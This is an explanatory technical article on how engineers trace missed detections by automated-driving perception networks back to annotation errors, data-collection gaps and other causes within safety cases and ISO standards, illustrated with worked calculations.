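# Tracing Perception Failures to Training-Data Causes in Safety Cases for Automated Driving

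## Learned perception, its training data and the safety case

An automated vehicle's perception component turns sensor data into a description of objects and road features. This component is now usually a trained neural network. Engineers give the network many recorded scenes with the correct answers, called labels, and a training program adjusts it until its outputs come close to those labels. Flaws in the scenes or labels, called data defects, may later cause the network to miss a pedestrian or a stop sign. The two main kinds of defect are annotation errors (wrong, missing or inconsistent labels) and collection gaps (conditions or objects that appear too rarely in the data or not at all).

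Engineers trace a perception error back to its data to find out what to repair and which of their safety claims for the vehicle no longer hold, because the wrong output alone shows neither. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples that would look identical to a driver. In one, a detector misses a stop sign because the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the network. In the other, the detector fails on a sign that also orders drivers to stop, because its training data held no similar signs. Collecting pictures of the unfamiliar sign is an obvious remedy for the second failure but would probably do little about the first. The second failure also undermines any claim that the training data covers the signs on the vehicle's roads. The patch doesn't affect that claim, but it undermines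 a claim about robustness.

### From recording to deployed model

Many of a detector's faults can arise before training starts. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of work. Engineers choose the sensors and their positions, write down what the dataset must contain, and send vehicles out to record. Because storage and annotation cost money, they select only recorded scenes that fill a requirement or should improve the model. Annotators then label these scenes, which for camera images usually means drawing a box round each object and naming its class. Other trained models now do much of this labelling, and people or further software check the results. A wrong label may therefore come from another model, and Abbaspour and colleagues note that these models' errors are hard to predict, which makes human review slow.

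The engineers divide the labelled scenes into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and keep the test set back for a final measurement. That measurement means little if the test set contains near-copies of training scenes, as happens when someone puts neighbouring video frames into different sets. Abbaspour and colleagues report a case from online mapping, the task of drawing lanes and road edges from sensor data. In two widely used datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, some locations appear in both the training and test data, and scores fell significantly once researchers split the data by geography. After testing, the company deploys the model, collects its mistakes from the road, corrects or adds labels, retrains and deploys again.

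Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, released the software and complete safety case of SMIRK, a small emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. They scripted 4,928 scenarios with a pedestrian and took ten frames a second from each. The simulator supplied the pedestrian's true position in every frame, so SMIRK offers almost no evidence about human labelling mistakes, but it offers more about data collection. The simulator had only eight human figures, and to keep the datasets separate the team trained on three of them, all adults. Two more adults went into the developers' own test set. The child, the construction worker and one businesswoman appeared only in the final verification data, so the detector had never processed an image of a child before that check.

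Training consists of a great many small corrections. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its internal calculations; SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output for an image x lies from the label y. The training program takes a small batch B of images, computes in which direction each parameter would have to move to reduce the loss, and takes a short step that way:

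θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the images i in B

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. Borg and colleagues used batches of eight and went through the training images ten times. Their validation set held 27,843 images, roughly a fifth of the development data, so the training set had about 111,000 images and the program took about 140,000 steps. A mislabelled image enters the sum ten times with a wrong y, and each time it moves the parameters in a somewhat wrong direction. No step is computed from a condition that nobody recorded, so the network's behaviour in that condition is a by-product of steps computed from other images.

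### Boxes, scores and misses

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Annotations have nearly the same form. A SMIRK label file, for example, has one row per object, giving the class and the box's centre, width and height.

The system discards boxes that score below a threshold. The SMIRK team chose a threshold of 0.448 because it produced false alarms at a rate of 0.1 percent per image on the validation data. A lower threshold would keep some faint detections but also more false alarms. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of being right. Networks are typically poorly calibrated, and the usual scores assume a fixed list of classes, but the open road contains objects outside that list.

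Engineers decide whether a detector has missed an object by comparing its boxes with the annotated ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator has drawn a box of 40 by 40 pixels around a stop sign, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box were 20 pixels off, the overlap would be 800 pixels, the union 2,400 and the IoU 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the sign in the first case but missed it in the second. The IoU falls below this threshold when the shift exceeds about 13 pixels, a third of the box's width.

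*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), a paper on predicting detector failures while the vehicle drives, uses a typical matching rule. The rule matches each predicted box to the annotated box of the same class with which it has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is at least 0.5. Any annotated object without a match counts as a missed detection. A detector can therefore miss a stop sign by returning no box, by returning one with too low a score, by placing it badly or by giving it the wrong class. There is no reason to expect the same data defect to cause all four mistakes.

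The rule is a convention, and others exist. Borg and colleagues define a miss more narrowly, as an annotated pedestrian for whom the model predicts no box at all. They count a box with an IoU below 0.5 as a false alarm. Anyone comparing miss rates from two safety cases should first check how each defines a miss.

Either way, the accuracy of the count depends on the annotations. One SMIRK false alarm had an IoU of 0.3 because the annotated box was suspiciously large, probably due to a single pedestrian pixel below the visible arm. The detector's smaller box was arguably better, and braking would have been correct if the pedestrian had been on a collision course. Keser and Knoll show frames from the KITTI driving dataset in which a detector correctly found distant vehicles, and in one case a bicycle, that the annotators had left out. The first step in investigating an apparent perception error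 is therefore to check that the label is right.

These comparisons require the system to output bounding boxes. Some recent end-to-end systems plan a path from sensor data without explicit perception outputs, so the definition of a missed detection cannot be applied to them.

### The safety case and its standards

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developer has to justify the belief that it is safe enough. The developer does this in a document called a safety case, or assurance case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adopt a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of the safety case that covers a trained component.

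The top claim of the component's safety case is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The argument is the reasoning by which lower-level claims together support this top claim. AMLAS first divides the argument into how engineers developed the component and how they deployed it. Evidence, such as test reports, inspection records and descriptions of the data, supports the lowest-level claims. SMIRK's safety case, which follows AMLAS, uses 34 items of evidence for a single detector in a very simple simulated world. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without proof. AMLAS explicitly assumes, at the top level, that the system's engineers allocated the right requirements to the component, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify this assumption.

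For a vehicle, the "defined environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic the system is designed to drive in. A safety claim holds only within the ODD. A dataset with no night scenes has a collection gap if the ODD includes night driving. If the ODD excludes night driving, the dataset doesn't need night scenes, but the vehicle must not drive itself after dark.

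A failure on the road may show that a claim in the safety case is false. It may also show that the evidence was weaker than it looked, for instance because the test scenes came from the same streets as the training scenes. Engineers then need to review every claim that cites the test report, including claims about objects that had no part in the incident. Hawkins and colleagues expect similar backtracking during development: after a failed check, engineers may have to return to model training, the data, or the requirements.

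Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the terms for such arguments in the car industry:

- ISO 26262, whose opening part is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error.
- ISO 21448, published by ISO (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, limitations of specification or performance that can cause unsafe behaviour although nothing has broken.
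- ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), appeared in December 2024 and adapts both of the older standards to vehicle components that use AI, with clauses on the life cycle of datasets and the root causes of errors.

The division of labour between the standards also applies within a perception component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a conventional pre-processing step, which stays under ISO 26262 even when it feeds a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an argument specific to each project, because ISO considers the field too fast-changing for detailed requirements. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and in October registered a project for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose second part is to contain general requirements.

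### Faults in code, faults in data and two meanings of "traceable"

ISO 21448 acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a type of systematic fault. It treats the two separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. This distinction matters in practice for trained models.

Suppose a routine for calculating braking distance takes a speed in kilometres per hour and treats it as metres per second. An engineer can replay the input, step through the program, find the faulty line and correct it, which fixes the result. Faults in real programs are often harder to find, particularly when they lie in timing or in the interaction of several parts, but there is usually some place in the code to look for. A perception component also contains ordinary code, which can have the same kind of fault, such as a bug that swaps the red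 and blue channels of an image.

When the code is correct and the detector still misses the sign, no faulty line of code explains the failure. The detector calculates its output using millions of parameters, each adjusted repeatedly over the whole training set. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers do not specify a network's properties, which emerge after training, and that two networks that perform equally well on their loss functions can have completely different weaknesses. Engineers can rarely identify which training images caused a failure by inspecting the detector's parameters.

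The word "traceability" therefore needs care, because engineers use it in two senses. Documented traceability consists of records. Abbaspour and colleagues use the word in this sense for links from each dataset requirement to the work that implements it and the checks that verify it, which let someone who changes the dataset see what else the change affects. With good records, an engineer can start from a failed model and list every image and label that went into it. Causal traceability requires evidence that the detector would not have made an error, or would have made it less often, if certain data had been different. An engineer can use records to identify data that could have caused the error, but needs other evidence to show that it did.

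Borg and colleagues fixed a perception failure in SMIRK without confirming whether a gap in the training data had caused it. On their test images with objects up to 80 metres away, the pedestrian detector raised false alarms in 444 images, or 0.42 percent, which was too many to meet its requirement. It mistook geometric shapes for pedestrians, cones about twice as often as spheres. The project's records of each dataset's contents show that the only such shape in the development data was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23 percent of the images. This suggests that a gap in data collection caused the false alarms, but confirming it would require adding cones and spheres to the training images, retraining the detector, and checking whether the false alarms went away. Borg and colleagues instead relied on another part of their design, an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training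 data. It cut the false alarms to 13 and lost 20 correct detections, and the system met its requirement. This fix works whether or not the data gap caused the false alarms, and the safety claim about false alarms now depends on the anomaly detector.

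## How a defect in training data becomes unsafe driving

A defect in training data causes harm only if several other things also go wrong. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes this sequence for a trained model whose output passes through further checks before the vehicle acts on it. The sequence fits well with an example from UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which a dataset lacks some kind of animal because nobody specified that the dataset should include it. If the missing animal is a deer, the steps in Burton's sequence are as follows.

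1. **Cause.** The training data contains no deer. Burton also counts limitations of the model's architecture as causes, so the chain need not begin with data.
2. **Insufficiency.** The trained network does not recognise deer. Burton's term for this is a lack of generalisation. The network has this property on every trip, including those on which no deer appears.
3. **Triggering condition.** A deer steps onto the road and exposes the insufficiency.
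4. **Erroneous output.** The network returns no box, or returns one with the wrong class.
5. **Failed compensation.** The post-processing (the checks between the network's output and the rest of the vehicle) does not catch the error. Such checks may reject outputs for unfamiliar images, repeat the calculation by another method, or test whether a result is physically plausible.
6. **Unsafe action.** The vehicle does not brake.

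ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates with motorway driving. A specification insufficiency is a flaw or omission in the specification, such as leaving out uncommon road signs. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the short range of a front radar. Both lead to hazards only in particular scenarios, so either can go unnoticed through a long period of driving. UL Solutions classifies an animal missing from the training data as a specification insufficiency, although an engineer inspecting the dataset would see a gap in data collection.

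Burton notes that misses may be harder to detect in post-processing than false alarms. A false alarm gives the checks a box to examine. He uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the proportion of errors that the checks detect. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, caught the false alarms in 431 of 444 images, a diagnostic coverage of 97 percent for that type of error.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a traffic-sign detector that processes a series of video frames, so the vehicle also has several chances to find each sign. How much this helps depends on whether misses are independent from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses stop signs in 10 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a sign in three consecutive frames is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If the detector misses one sign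 in ten in every frame and always finds the others, the probability is 10 percent. A data-collection gap is likely to cause persistent misses, because the unfamiliar sign or the heavy rain is still there in the next frame.

### From faults to insufficiencies

Burton adapted his model from one that Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues published in 2004 for computer systems in general. In the older model, a fault, such as a wrong line of code, can lie dormant until an input activates it. The fault then puts the system into an erroneous state, and if nothing corrects that state, the system fails to do its job. Burton replaces the fault with the insufficiency and the erroneous state with the wrong output. In both models, engineers can reduce the risk by removing the causes of faults or by stopping their effects from spreading.

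The analogy is imperfect because a lack of generalisation, unlike a faulty line of code, has no location. It describes how a network behaves over a whole set of inputs. Engineers infer it from errors, so their explanations can easily become circular. Saying that a detector missed a deer because it generalises poorly to deer adds nothing unless someone has tested it on other images of deer.

A fault is also a departure from a specification. Burton notes that for all but the most trivial applications, nobody can specify the correct output for every input. Safety requirements for a trained model therefore allow some wrong outputs, and a single missed sign may not violate any of them.

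The remedies differ too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) attributes ISO 21448's separate terminology to the need for measures other than those in ISO 26262. For example, the paper found no way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept in the presence of sensor noise using that standard's methods.

The terms "error" and "fault" are not used consistently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes first. In the model of Avizienis and colleagues, the error comes after the fault. Readers of a supplier's incident report should check whether "error" means a person's mistake or a network's wrong output.

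### The safety contract and the measured failure rate

Whether a wrong output counts as a failure depends on what the system has to guarantee. Burton expresses this as a safety contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

I is the set of possible inputs. A(i) is true if input i meets the assumptions, for instance that the camera works and the vehicle is inside its ODD. M_S(i) is the output of the whole machine learning system, including post-processing, and G is true if that output meets the guarantees, for instance that it includes every pedestrian within a certain distance. The contract requires every input that meets the assumptions to yield an output that meets the guarantees. An error that post-processing corrects does not breach the contract, and neither does any output for an image from outside the ODD.

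No team can test every input. Burton therefore turns to the quantitative acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 and requires only that the guarantees hold with at least a probability AC when the assumptions do. In this calculation each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs on the road:

Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

P_ODD is the probability distribution of inputs in the ODD. Since nobody knows it fully, Burton substitutes a measured failure rate, which is a simple count over the test inputs:

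λ = (number of inputs that meet A but not G) ÷ (number of inputs that meet A), with the requirement 1 − λ > AC

Suppose a team requires AC = 0.98 and tests its system on 10,000 images that meet the assumptions, 200 of them taken in heavy rain. The system breaches the guarantees on 40 of the rain images (20 percent) and on 98 of the others (1 percent). The measured failure rate is 138/10,000, or 1.38 percent, so 1 − λ is 0.9862 and the system passes.

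Heavy rain makes up 2 percent of that test set. If it makes up 10 percent of the inputs on the vehicle's actual routes, the failure rate is 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 20 percent = 2.9 percent, and the same system fails its criterion. It passes only if heavy rain makes up less than about 5.3 percent of inputs. The team could exclude heavy rain from the assumptions. The measured failure rate would then drop to 1 percent without any change to the detector, but the vehicle would have to stop driving itself in heavy rain.

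Burton's measured rate gives every test input equal weight, so it is accurate only if conditions appear in the test set as often as they do on the road. Engineers can estimate how common rain is from weather records, but they have much less data on combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in rain at dusk with headlights behind it. There are far more combinations than a fleet can record, and their frequencies differ between cities and change over the years. A condition missing from the test set adds nothing to λ. If the training and test images came from the same recording drives, a gap in one set is probably also in the other, and the test will not reveal it.

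Very low target failure rates are also hard to verify by driving alone. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy, give an example in which the probability of two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian must stay below one in a million per hour. Even if the hours driven were independent and perfectly representative, a team would need about three million of them without such an event to support that figure with 95 percent confidence. This would take one vehicle about 340 years of continuous driving. Mickle and Nelson's refined requirements therefore include a qualitative one, that the developer demonstrate sufficient diversity among the pedestrians. Burton likewise wants to combine direct measurement with evidence about the model's particular insufficiencies. He calls the remaining step from the evidence to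 a conclusion about the real failure rate a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

### The chain in ISO/PAS 8800

Burton published his model while ISO was still drafting ISO/PAS 8800, and he proposed that the document refer to a causal model of safety. The published edition proposes one and uses it to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. The full text is behind a paywall, and for clause 6.7, which contains the causal model, the free preview shows only the headings: "Cause-and-effect chain", "Root cause classes" and "Error classification based on the safety impact".

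*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the ISO wording. In clause 6.7.1, an AI "triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency". This causes an AI error, which can propagate through the AI system. According to the paper, clause 13.3 requires developers to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies in their safety analysis. ISO's chain closely resembles Burton's but is wider. Burton leaves faults in the computer that runs the model to the older functional safety standards, while ISO's chain can include both those faults, such as a failed chip, and training-data defects, such as missing deer.

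The contents of clause 6.7.2, on root-cause classes, can only be inferred from open sources. Mickle and Nelson name three origins of functional insufficiencies under the standard: data (for example, the collection strategy), design (for example, how developers optimise the model's parameters) and the specification of requirements. They link these to clauses 11, 10 and 9 respectively, but do not cite 6.7.2. These three are probably the root-cause classes in 6.7.2, though there may be others, because ISO also includes systematic errors and random hardware errors in the standard's scope.

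If the inference is right, the classes overlap. The missing deer is a data problem that arose from a requirements problem, so an investigator could defend either label. The labels may also change, because ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the terms for the full standard ISO is preparing.

### Other causes of the same miss

Bad data is only one possible cause of a missed stop sign. *UniSTPA* (2025), a method for analysing hazards in end-to-end driving systems, lists data quality, annotation and network architecture as separate possible causes within perception training. For late requests for a human to take over, it also includes communication latency and decision thresholds. The table below lists the main alternatives to a data defect and an observation that would point to each.

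| Rival cause | How the vehicle comes to miss a stop sign | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | The requirements omit temporary stop signs, so nobody collects them | The dataset meets all its documented requirements |
| Model capacity | The network cannot represent the difference between the sign and its surroundings | The detector misses such signs even in correctly labelled training images |
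| Training procedure | Developers chose poor settings or stopped training too early | Retraining on the same data with other settings removes the error |
| Sensor limits | Glare or distance leaves too little of the sign in the image | A person cannot find the sign in the raw image either |
| Pre-processing | Resizing or noise removal erases the sign | The sign is visible in the raw image but not in the network's input |
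| Post-processing | A threshold or tracking rule discards a correct box | The network's unfiltered output contains the box |

The last three rival explanations are the easiest to check if the vehicle kept the raw image, the network's input and the network's unfiltered output. Hawkins describes a system in which all three could apply. Software first evens out the lighting, removes noise and resizes the image, and may reject an image that is too dark. After detection, an object database combines the result with information from other channels. The database has limited capacity and must merge or discard objects, so the vehicle could lose a sign that the detector had found.

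Specification problems are harder to separate from data defects because a perception task is hard to describe completely. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) attributes this to an environment that is complex and changes over time. Burton gives the example of a requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road". Developers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many consecutive mistakes it can make before the vehicle behaves unsafely. If they leave out a case, the dataset may lack it too. Adding the missing images without correcting the specification repairs that dataset, but the next one may have the same gap.

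*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) distinguishes limitations due to a network's "nature", the built-in properties of its architecture, from those due to "nurture", which covers biased data, poor labels and insufficient training. Developers can often improve the latter. The same weakness may have either origin. For example, a small sticker may fool a network because the network was poorly trained or because of how such networks separate classes.

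In practice, defects in the data can be hard to distinguish from faults in the model or its training. A high error rate on training images may mean the network is too small, but inconsistent labels can also cause it. Burton adds that a model can overfit in some parts of the ODD (learn its examples too closely to cope with new ones) and underfit in others (fail to learn the general pattern). Removing an error by changing the training settings doesn't prove that the data is sound. For instance, giving rare signs more weight during training can compensate for having too few pictures of them. Several causes may also act together, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

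### Working forward and backward

Engineers can follow the causal chain in either direction. In forward analysis, they start with a possible defect or insufficiency and work out what harm it could do. FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) is a long-established example. In backward analysis, they start with a failure and look for its causes. Burton calls these inductive and deductive analysis, respectively, and recommends using both.

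Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector, shows why tracing a failure back to its cause is harder than tracing a cause forward to a failure. Working forward, he connects an incomplete specification with a lack of generalisation, which can lead to missed or misclassified pedestrians. As a countermeasure, he proposes a balanced training set, measured by how much of the operational design domain (ODD) it covers. An engineer working backward from a missed pedestrian finds at least two possible causes in the same analysis, a lack of generalisation and a lack of robustness to small changes in the image. For the second, Burton proposes adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images.

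Pavlitska and colleagues start from five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with a threat analysis from the automotive cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Poor generalisation can lead to a collision when the network fails to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions, and they rate the severity of this hazard as fatal. Inefficiency is another cause that does not come from the data, since a correct detection can arrive too late for the vehicle to brake. They also consider deliberate data defects. An attacker who adds manipulated images to the training set can make the network misbehave in chosen situations, and they rate this risk as high, partly because they consider the attack easy.

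These ratings are the judgement of three researchers, as they acknowledge, and do not rest on incident data. They are a reasonable basis for deciding to monitor a dataset for tampering, but they cannot show how often tampering has caused a crash or whether it caused a particular one. Forward analysis in general can establish that a path from a defect to a hazard exists and that a countermeasure addresses it, but only for defects the engineers have already thought of.

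Backward analysis starts from an event known to have happened, so it can reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. But finding the right cause among many can be difficult, as an experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues suggests. They altered 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, such as adding brightness, fog or motion blur, and measured how one driving model's planned path changed. Working forward, they compared altered clips with clean ones and found that all seven alterations had an effect. They also tested whether a trained classifier could work backward from signals further down the system to the alteration responsible. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for always guessing the most common alteration.

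Priyadershi and colleagues applied SHAP, a popular explanation tool that divides a model's prediction among its input features, and obtained a ranked list. The responsible alteration was among the top five items in about half of the silent failures they examined. In one case the true cause, brightness, came eighth. They argue that no ranking, however accurate, can supply the chain of causes and effects that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, because a list doesn't connect causes to effects. Their argument assumes that "causal" in the standard requires evidence about what happens when someone changes the cause, and they concede that other readings are possible. A fitted causal graph did supply links, but it connected only three of the seven alterations to a change in the planned path.

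The study tested one model, and its alterations were triggering conditions rather than data defects. The researchers knew the triggering condition in every clip because they had introduced it themselves. An engineer investigating a real miss has to find the triggering condition first, then trace it to the insufficiency it exposed, and then to the data.

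## Linking safety requirements to dataset requirements

Once engineers know which condition exposed a miss, such as heavy rain, they must decide which data to examine. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to prepare for this during development by tracing dataset requirements to the AI system's safety requirements. A dataset requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how annotators must label it.

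Hawkins, writing for the British standards body BSI, builds such a chain for a detector of stop signs on UK roads, from the number of signs a vehicle may miss to the images in the training data. At each step he replaces one claim with another that is easier to check. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, note that such a replacement needs its own justification, which must show that the new requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. They call a reason for doubting a claim a "defeater", and several links in the stop-sign chain have one.

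### From missed signs to missed frames

The chain starts with a hazard analysis that sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the vehicle should meet over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any single sign. They then work out how many frames with a detection the vehicle needs before it can respond safely, and how far away the sign must be for a comfortable stop. Hawkins omits the numbers in these calculations but gives three resulting safety requirements:

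- **SR1:** The component must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The system must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80-metre distance depends on an assumed top speed. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² can stop within 80 metres from about 64 km/h, but needs about 193 metres from 100 km/h. If the company later allows higher speeds, SR1 may no longer be adequate, even if the detector and its data are unchanged.

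SR1 also counts frames, whereas the hazard analysis counts signs. A detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty can satisfy SR1, so it gives little protection against the persistent misses that collection gaps tend to cause. Borg and colleagues guard against such misses in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, by also requiring that, in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

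SR2 has a simpler problem in that it is not yet well-defined. Read literally, it forbids only a false-detection rate above 99 percent, so almost any detector would satisfy it. It presumably means that in more than 99 percent of such frames, the component must return no stop sign.

### From detection rate to average precision

A developer needs a target they can measure on a set of test images. Hawkins therefore combines SR1, SR2 and SR3 into a machine learning requirement, MLR1, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

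Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of annotated objects that it finds. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies. Mean average precision is the average of AP over all classes, so for stop signs alone it equals their AP.

An AP of 0.90 does not imply 95 percent detection. Precision can never exceed 1, so the area can never exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, r_max:

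AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from 0 to r_max, ≤ r_max

An AP of 0.90 thus guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90 percent of signs at some threshold, which may be too low to use on the road. Suppose each of 1,000 test frames contains one stop sign. The detector finds 900 of them without a false alarm and misses the other 100 at every threshold. Its AP is 0.90, so the detector meets MLR1, but it misses the sign in twice as many frames as SR1 allows. If the vehicle's threshold then discards 150 of the correct boxes because of their low scores, the detection rate falls to 75 percent, but the AP stays at 0.90 because it is calculated across all thresholds.

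For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues report separate results for pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view, whose bounding boxes touch the edge of the image. On the final verification images, AP for this group was 0.93, but recall at the chosen threshold was only 84 percent. On the developers' own test images, AP was 0.92 and recall was 78 percent.

The link to SR3 is also weak, because AP measures a box's position by its overlap with the annotated box. Suppose a sign 80 metres away has an annotated box of 40 by 40 pixels, and the detector returns a box of 36 by 36 pixels inside it. The IoU is 1,296/1,600 = 0.81, a good match. But if the vehicle estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign 80 × 40/36 = 89 metres away, about 9 metres too far. A laser scanner or a map might correct this, but MLR1 doesn't measure whether they do.

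Hawkins recognises that MLR1 needs validating against all three safety requirements, including a conversion from image overlap to real distances, but does not do this in the example. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their criteria but still behave in unintended ways. It is safer to specify recall within 80 metres at the threshold the vehicle actually uses, and to set separate limits for false alarms and position errors. SMIRK's requirements are closer to this. An investigator shouldn't rule out that a detector misses too many signs just because it passed MLR1.

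### From the model to the images

A second machine learning requirement, MLR2, covers robustness. The AP of 0.90 must hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins derives five dataset requirements, DR1 to DR5, from MLR1 and MLR2. He then applies them to about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign.

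| Dataset requirement | Check or remedy | Defect that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The recording camera differs, but has comparable performance and the same resolution | A different viewpoint or road layout |
| DR2: All signs in the images are found on UK roads | Staff remove images of signs that don't apply in the UK | No images of signs used only in the UK |
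| DR3: Each box contains the whole sign, including any obscured part | Annotators receive training, and reviewers check random samples | Rare errors, oversized boxes and signs without boxes |
| DR4: Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | Staff merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs | Too few images of a particular wildlife warning |
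| DR5: Samples represent each viable combination of the features in MLR2 | Analysts find too few images with high rain and add synthetic ones | Missing combinations and unrealistic rain |

The German origin of the images affects where signs appear as well as which signs appear. Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs are mostly on the right of the image, rather than on the left as in Britain. Whether this difference matters depends on the detector and how it was trained, but checks of camera resolution and sign types would not reveal it.

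The remedy for DR4 makes the counts more even by merging categories, without adding images. If the dataset has very few warnings about one animal, merging them with warnings about others hides the shortage, so an investigator would need the counts from before the merger.

DR3 is incomplete. A box as large as the whole image would satisfy it, since the entire sign is inside. Borg and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that no box be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. They separately require correct labels for every pedestrian. DR3 has no equivalent, so an annotator can overlook a stop sign without violating it. The overlooked sign has no box, so reviewers who sample from the existing boxes will never find it.

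Random checks can estimate the overall error rate, but they are poor at finding rare clusters of errors. Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen boxes from a total of 52,000 and find no mistakes. They can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent (3 divided by 500), but there could still be about 310 wrong boxes. Suppose also that 200 of the images show half-hidden stop signs in heavy rain, and that 60 of these have wrong boxes. The chance that the random sample includes none of the 60 is about 56 percent. A check of 50 boxes drawn only from those 200 images would find about 15 errors on average. These figures assume that reviewers recognise wrong boxes. If they have misunderstood the labelling instructions in the same way as the annotators, checking more boxes won't reveal the resulting errors.

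The development team started with a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck, and none of the five requirements covers the data used to train that network. Hawkins argues that driving scenes are similar enough for both vehicles. Even if they are, the truck's training data also influenced the detector's parameters, and a defect in that data could contribute to a miss.

### The shortage of heavy rain

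DR5 is hard to satisfy because the features in MLR2 have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, while the German dataset has on average about 1,200 images per class of sign. An average class could not cover them all even if every image showed a different combination. The word "viable" excludes some combinations, such as strong glare in dense fog, but developers need to record which ones they excluded. If an excluded combination does occur on the road, counting the images in the dataset will not reveal the gap.

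Hawkins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using road signs as another example. Combining 43 classes of sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion gives 16,856 combinations. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems and want developers to document the gaps and explain why they do not undermine safety.

In the stop-sign example, analysts found a shortage in only one level of one feature, high rain. Hawkins remedies it with synthetic images. Developers use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and reviewers check random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

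Reviewers can judge whether an image looks like heavy rain, but they can't easily tell whether the artificial drops and blur affect the sign's appearance as real rain in front of this camera would. If nearly all the heavy-rain images are synthetic, the detector may learn to cope only with synthetic rain. Hawkins and colleagues caution that a model can fit to the artefacts of simulated images, and they require developers to show that differences between simulation and reality do not matter for safety.

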